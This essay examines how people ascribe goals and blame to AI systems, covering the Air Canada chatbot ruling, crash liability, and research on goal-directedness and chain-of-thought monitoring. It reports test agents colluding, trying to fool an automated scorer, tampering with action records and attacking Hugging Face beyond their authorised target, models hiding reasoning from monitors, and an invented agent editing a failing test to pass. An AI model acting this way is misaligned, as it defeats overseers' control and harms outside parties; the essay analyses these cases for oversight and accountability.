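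According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and gave no reasons. The famous argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity is partly a paraphrase by the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, who wrote that this was "in effect" the airline's position. Taken literally, the airline's argument would also cover a person in its call centre, so it doesn't depend on the chatbot having a mind or a goal.

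Rivers called it a remarkable submission. He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was as responsible for its answers as for any static page. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The decision is clear but carries little legal weight. In an email discussion among legal scholars, Daly (2024) noted that an employee, perhaps without legal training, had represented the airline. In the same discussion, Steve Hedley called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially.

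Stanford's managers came closer to blaming a machine when they pointed to a "very complex" algorithm to explain their 2020 vaccine list. The algorithm was a fairly simple formula, written by people, that gave points for things such as age and type of job. Resident physicians scored badly because they tended to be young and had no fixed department to list. Some doctors chanted against the algorithm, but they were protesting against the hospital's leaders, who promised to change the plan.

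In early January 2026, some news outlets reported that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had apologised for generating sexualised images of children. Grok had written the apology because a user asked for one. When another user asked for a defiant refusal to apologise, it wrote that instead. Unlike an apology from a company spokesperson, Grok's text did not commit xAI to anything. Headlines about the apology could therefore give readers the impression that someone had taken responsibility for the images. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, still opened an investigation into X, the social network on which Grok operates.

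### Machine, operator or company

In these cases, people often described machines as seeing, determining or deciding, but there is little sign that this reduced what any company had to pay. The law is part of the reason. Rivers didn't have to consider how intelligent the chatbot seemed, because he treated it as part of a website. Jurors in Florida couldn't assign blame to a machine the way participants in a vignette experiment can when they rate a robot six out of seven for blame.

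The presence of a human at the controls seems to have mattered more. Vasquez and McGee were both supposed to be watching the road. Vasquez was the only person convicted over the Tempe crash, and the jury in McGee's case assigned him two thirds of the fault. Cruise had nobody in the car, and the consequences fell on the company and its managers. Similarly, in experiments by Awad and colleagues, people blamed a machine less if it shared the driving with a human.

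The resemblance could easily be a coincidence. Vasquez faced a criminal charge, which prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt, while the Florida jury only had to decide whether a defect had more likely than not contributed to the harm. Cruise's staff had also given regulators an incomplete account, which would probably have angered them even if someone had been in the driving seat.

Elish's idea explains the Tempe prosecution better than the other cases. In Florida, Tesla tried to put all the blame on the driver and has so far failed. But a jury may be harder on a manufacturer when a bystander has died than when a driver has crashed through his own carelessness, and most people killed in crashes involving Autopilot have been the drivers.

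The sample is also skewed toward famous cases, because a record verdict against Tesla gets far more attention than a confidential settlement or a finding that the driver was at fault. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports, for example, that the safety board found in 2026 that a Tesla driver in Texas had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down before hitting a house and killing a 76-year-old woman. A researcher could get a fairer picture by taking every crash that companies reported to the federal regulator in one year, noting whether the first news stories described the car, the driver or the company as the one that acted, and following each case to see who paid.

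## Explaining what AI agents did to the people who oversee them

The crash investigators in Tempe had to explain less than six seconds of driving. An AI agent, a system built on a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, may work for days and leave a record too long for anyone to read. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists three jobs for the people who oversee these systems: auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use, and investigating incidents afterwards.

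Knowing a system's goal is more useful for predicting its behavior when it plans over many steps, but the goal is also harder to identify. Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest trip to Leeds. The agent opens forty web pages, writes a short program to compare fares and checks the user's calendar. These actions have little in common except that they all help to book the trip. But each also has its own immediate purpose, and someone who saw only the program might think the agent was trying to build a fare-comparison tool.

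An agent also has many more options than a satnav, which can only choose roads. The agent can do anything its software access allows, including things nobody thought to forbid. Its goal may come from the user's instruction, its training or another agent's message.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring distinguishes mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. An agent that deletes a folder may have confused two names, ignored a rule against deleting anything, or got rid of the results of a failed attempt. The log entry would be the same in each case, but an overseer who knew the agent's aim would respond differently to each.

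### Ability and effort

One way to test whether an agent is pursuing a goal is to compare its actions with the best way of reaching that goal. But an agent can fall short because the task is too hard for it, so Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how far a model uses its abilities to reach the goal.

For example, suppose an agent, tested on each skill separately, finds the right file 90% of the time and summarises a file correctly 90% of the time. If it used both skills fully and its failures were unrelated, it should find and correctly summarise the right file about 81% of the time. If it manages only 50%, lack of skill doesn't explain the gap. Everitt and colleagues would call such an agent less than fully goal-directed. They tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most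 were not fully goal-directed. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how persistent today's agents are.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, proposed a measure that is easier to compute. It is based on whether a system's behaviour looks nearly optimal for many simple goals that each give a reward in only a few situations. They tested it in very small artificial environments.

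*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports tests that changed an agent's surroundings. The agent coped when the researchers altered a task without making it harder, and when it had to reach one goal on the way to another. But irrelevant things that looked like goals could sway it. An overseer who had only watched the agent work without such distractions might therefore mispredict what it would do when they were present.

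The researchers also used probes, small programs trained to read particular information from a model's internal activity. They looked for information relevant to the goal before and after the agent had reasoned about its task. A probe could help an overseer who doesn't trust an agent's own account, but finding information inside a model doesn't prove that the model uses it to decide what to do.

In tests like these, researchers choose a goal and measure how well the agent pursues it. An investigator usually has to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour instead. A low score for the assigned goal doesn't show whether the agent was pursuing it, because a careless agent and an agent pursuing a different goal could get the same score.

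### Lessons from talking apes

Some researchers study whether AI systems can scheme, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals their developers don't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They think the ape researchers credited the animals with too many human traits, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and they warn researchers who study scheming against making the same mistakes.

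In a famous anecdote from that period, the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed for the water and then for the bird. A single line from an agent's log is weak evidence for the same reason, especially if someone picked it out of thousands of pages because it was striking.

Defenders of goal terms can cite Dennett's view that such terms are justified wherever they predict behaviour. This is a good answer to anyone who would ban the terms altogether, but Summerfield and colleagues complain mainly about evidence. If an investigator thinks up a goal after reading the log, it is no better than the desire ascribed to Dennett's lectern until she tests it against rival goals in a new case.

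Saying that an agent is "scheming" also takes more evidence than saying it is "trying to pass the test", because a scheming agent must have some idea of what its overseers know and be acting to hide something from them. An agent can try to pass a test without considering its overseers at all, much as Pepper could choose a cup without suspecting a trick.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag from a target program by exploiting a specific weakness in its code. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks can't be done in the intended way. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and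 datasets.

OpenAI let three outside investigators spend six days at its offices. Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), concluded that the agents' main motive seems to have been learning how the automatic scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

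The best evidence for this is that the agents already had the answers but lacked information about the scorer. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. Many were also confident that their own task was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a proper solution. Most of their joint effort over the previous day or two had gone into ways of fooling the scorer, and the attack grew out of that work.

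The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts. OpenAI had not set it up to do that, so they could have passed just by submitting their flags. An onlooker who knew this, and knew that the agents wanted to pass, would have expected them to submit the flags and stop. To predict what they actually did, she would also have needed to know what they believed, as in the false-belief task.

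METR also had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and tag every reason those agents had written down for joining.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
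| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly every agent had several reasons. When METR's AI agents had to pick a main reason for each of the 100 agents, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR adds that these two reasons were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want records of other attempts to see how the scorer had handled those attempts.

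METR's evidence therefore makes it less likely that stealing answers was the main motive, but doesn't rule it out. Hugging Face, however, said its own investigation indicated an attempt to obtain answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR had the advantage of knowing which answers the agents already had.

METR found stronger evidence that the agents had not misunderstood the task. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often wrote that what they were doing was unintended, and METR saw no agent conclude that the attack was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." One agent refused to take part on ethical grounds. Another carried on but decided not to delete or reboot any of Hugging Face's machines.

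The agents also shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. Anyone predicting their behavior from the goal "pass my own test" would have been wrong. A researcher pointed out that earlier training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this behavior, but METR's investigation did not cover training.

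Many agents wanted to tamper with the record of their actions. In the cases METR saw, their written reasons were always about fooling the automatic scorer, never humans.

The way the attack ended supports METR's account less than it appears to. The agents lost interest as they failed to find anything useful about the scorer, which fits that account. But a large share of them had also stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and that would have reduced activity whatever the agents wanted.

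METR acknowledges that its staff did not carefully check the tags. The model that produced them, GPT-5.6 Sol, also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries, although the ones that METR found were small and obvious tests. The conclusion about the scorer is still fairly convincing because it fits not only the tags but also what the agents knew and what they had been working on before.

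Nobody has tested the conclusion on new behaviour. OpenAI says it has deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents, and METR could not run it. An investigator with access to the model could put new agents in a sealed copy of the test, give them one folder about the scorer and another of solved tasks, and see which they opened first.

### A motive for the agents and fault in the company

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

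The complaint also ascribes a goal to the models, alleging that OpenAI knew they could take destructive and deceptive actions "to complete their assigned tasks". This strengthens the case against the company. A man who knows that his dog wants to chase cats has more reason to shut the gate. In the same way, a company that knows its agents will go to great lengths to finish a task has more reason to contain them, especially when some of the tasks it gives them may be impossible.

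Under Malle and colleagues' theory of blame, the agents' motive is relevant to what OpenAI could have foreseen but doesn't reduce the company's duty to prevent the harm. A person can accept everything METR says about the motive and still side with either party in the lawsuit.

Some of METR's findings support the claim that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI's agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards during training since May. In early July their activity caused an outage, after which OpenAI paused several evaluations, made changes and approved a restart on July 7. But METR doesn't establish how much of this the people who approved the restart understood. METR had also agreed with OpenAI not to assess the company's safeguards, so its report can't show whether they were adequate.

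Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance rules. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. According to Xinhua, the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

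OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. His first point may not help the company much, because if every major lab knew of the problem, OpenAI could foresee it. The allegations are unproven, and a court may find that OpenAI's precautions were reasonable given what it knew at the time.

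### Written reasoning as evidence

METR could say so much about the agents' motives because the agents wrote down their reasoning, called a chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had argued that this text gives overseers a rare chance to watch for an intent to misbehave, but warned that the method is imperfect and the chance might not last.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were bad at controlling what they wrote while reasoning, and treated this as reassuring for people who monitor models by reading that text. By November, OpenAI's researchers were less optimistic. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models will become harder to monitor through their written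 reasoning as they become more intelligent, though they called their two measures imperfect.

The first of those measures is how well a model can reason without writing anything down. If it can do this, an investigator may find no written trace of the aim behind an action, but she can't conclude that the model had no aim. The second is how well a model can control what it writes. A model that is good at this could leave its real aim out of a long and otherwise sensible text.

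AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says AISI found that recent models can solve much harder problems than earlier ones without writing out the steps, and are better at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to. It also notes that AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use, when nobody has told them to.

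Written reasoning is still evidence of an agent's aims, but investigators should give it less weight than they would have a year ago. It was probably quite candid in the Hugging Face case, though it may be less so in later ones. Although the Hugging Face agents put great effort into altering the record of their actions, METR found no similar effort to alter their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on that text.

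The loss will matter most when an action looks harmless by itself. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes new research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. An overseer can see that an agent shouldn't be attacking another company without reading its reasoning, but she might need the reasoning to see that something is wrong when it changes one number in a file.

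### What people add to an explanation

Even when an investigator's evidence is good, the people she reports it to will fill any gaps themselves. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) describe which gaps matter. Drawing on research into how people explain each other's behaviour, they argue that people tend to see an AI as an actor with its own picture of the world. A user can take even a highlighted phrase in a text as the program's reason for its answer.

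In the paper's main example, debris covers a self-driving car's camera, and the car misreads a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h. It therefore speeds up, hits a bump it couldn't have detected, leaves the road and crashes into a wall. A complete explanation has four parts, which also fit the Hugging Face case.

| Part of the explanation | The car | The agents |
|---|---|---|
| How the machine represents the situation | The limit is 50 km/h | The scorer will read our transcripts |
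| What led it to represent things that way | The sign, the camera and the debris | A published paper about the test |
| Causes that didn't work through its picture of the world | The bump | Many agents stopped running at once |
| A contrast case | With a clean camera, it would have driven at 20 km/h | If OpenAI had told them how the scorer worked, they might have submitted their flags |

When an explanation leaves something out, people fill the gap with a guess. In another of Jacovi and colleagues' examples, a program classifies a cat in a photograph as a carnivore, and the user learns that it recognised whiskers. She assumes that it detected the cat's whiskers, but it may have mistaken long blades of grass for whiskers. If so, it will also classify other animals standing in long grass as carnivores. The explanation, though true, would then lead her to a wrong prediction because it left out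 what caused the program to register whiskers.

Jacovi and colleagues call an explanation successful if it gives the user an idea of the machine that the machine's later behavior doesn't contradict. They therefore want users to be able to ask a system questions and try out other cases.

This standard is close to Dennett's, but a user's idea can be wrong and still survive every case she checks. The paper partly acknowledges this weakness and leaves it to society or regulators to decide how much checking is enough. For an agent that could do serious harm in rare cases, a few ordinary days without a contradiction would not be enough. The analysis also relies on imagined users, so it identifies possible mistakes but doesn't measure how often people make them.

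### Three reports on an edited test

An invented case shows what this means for someone writing an incident report. A company uses an AI agent to maintain its invoicing software. The software has 40 tests, each of which runs part of the code and compares the result with an expected figure. One test is failing, and a manager tells the agent to make all the tests pass. The next morning they all pass and the new code is live, but somebody then notices that the agent edited the test that had been failing.

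The report could describe only the mechanism:

> The expected tax in test 17 was £10.05, but the code gave £10.04. The agent changed the rounding code twice, and the test failed both times. It then changed the expected figure in the test to £10.04. All 40 tests passed, and the release system published the code.

Anyone can check these sentences against the log, and they are enough for an engineer who has to undo the change. But she can't use them to predict what the agent will do with the next test it can't pass. They also leave out how the agent represented the situation, so one reader will assume that it cheated and another that it thought the figure was wrong.

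A report by goal is shorter:

> The agent wanted the tests to pass, so when it couldn't fix the code, it changed the test.

The writer has presented a guess as a fact, though her explanation does yield a prediction and many readers would find it satisfying. She has also left out everyone who made the edit possible. The experiments on blame give little reason to think readers would excuse those people as a result, but readers who wanted to prevent a repeat wouldn't know whom to ask.

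The third version keeps the goal but treats it as a question:

> After two failed attempts to fix the code, the agent changed the expected figure in test 17 from £10.05 to £10.04. The log and the file history confirm this. The team does not yet know why the agent did it. It may have been trying to pass the tests by any means. It may have been trying to get the tax right and believed that the test was out of date, which is what it wrote at the time. Or it may have taken the instruction as permission to edit tests. To find out, the team will run the agent 20 times on each of two copies of the job. In one copy, the tax rules in the project folder confirm the figure of £10.05. In the other, the instruction forbids changes to the tests. Ruth Ellery wrote the instruction to make all the tests pass. Colin Marsh gave the agent permission to edit the tests. Petra Lind set the release system to publish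 any code that passes them, without human review. The model's supplier chose its training objective, and the team has asked whether training rewarded the model for passing tests.

The two copies separate the three explanations, in the same way that the driver's second trip separated two explanations of her satnav's route.

| What the agent is trying to do | If the tax rules confirm £10.05 | If it may not edit tests |
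|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests by any means | Edits the test | Adds a line to the code that gives £10.05 for this one invoice |
| Get the tax right, believing the test out of date | Fixes the code or reports that it can't | Reports that the test looks wrong |
| Follow an instruction that seemed to allow edits | Edits the test | Fixes the code or reports that it can't |

Marsh can lock the tests before he has the results, because a lock would prevent this edit whatever the agent was trying to do. He will learn from the results whether the lock is enough. If the agent wants to pass by any means, it will cheat in the code instead, where people are less likely to notice, and Lind will need someone to read the code before it goes live.

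Some parts of the third report are much better supported than others. The log shows the edit and the order of events, and the company's records show who wrote the instruction, gave the permission and set up the release system. The agent's note that the test was out of date is some evidence for the second explanation, but an agent that was cheating might have written the same thing. Until the team runs the copies, all three goals and any role that training played remain untested. The list of goals may also be incomplete.

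Even the trials can't prove much about rare behaviour. If the agent leaves the test alone in all 20 runs of the first copy, the team can be 95% confident only that it would edit the test in fewer than about 14% of such jobs. The copies should also look like ordinary work, because AISI found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them.

Naming Ellery, Marsh and Lind doesn't mean they are to blame. Ellery's instruction was normal, and if no agent at the company had ever edited a test, Marsh may have had no reason to expect it. If agents had done so twice that month, he and Lind would bear much more of the blame. This is the same kind of dispute as the one between California and OpenAI, and knowing the agent's goal isn't enough to settle it.

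The third version takes more work, and the first may be enough for a one-penny error. After a serious incident, a company could send out the mechanistic version the same day and the full one later. METR recommends something similar on a larger scale, according to the news site The Decoder. METR wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs where they can. It accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

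Nobody has yet tested whether overseers do better with the third version. An experimenter could give each overseer one of the three reports, ask what the agent will do when it is not allowed to edit tests, and then see who catches the extra line in the code.
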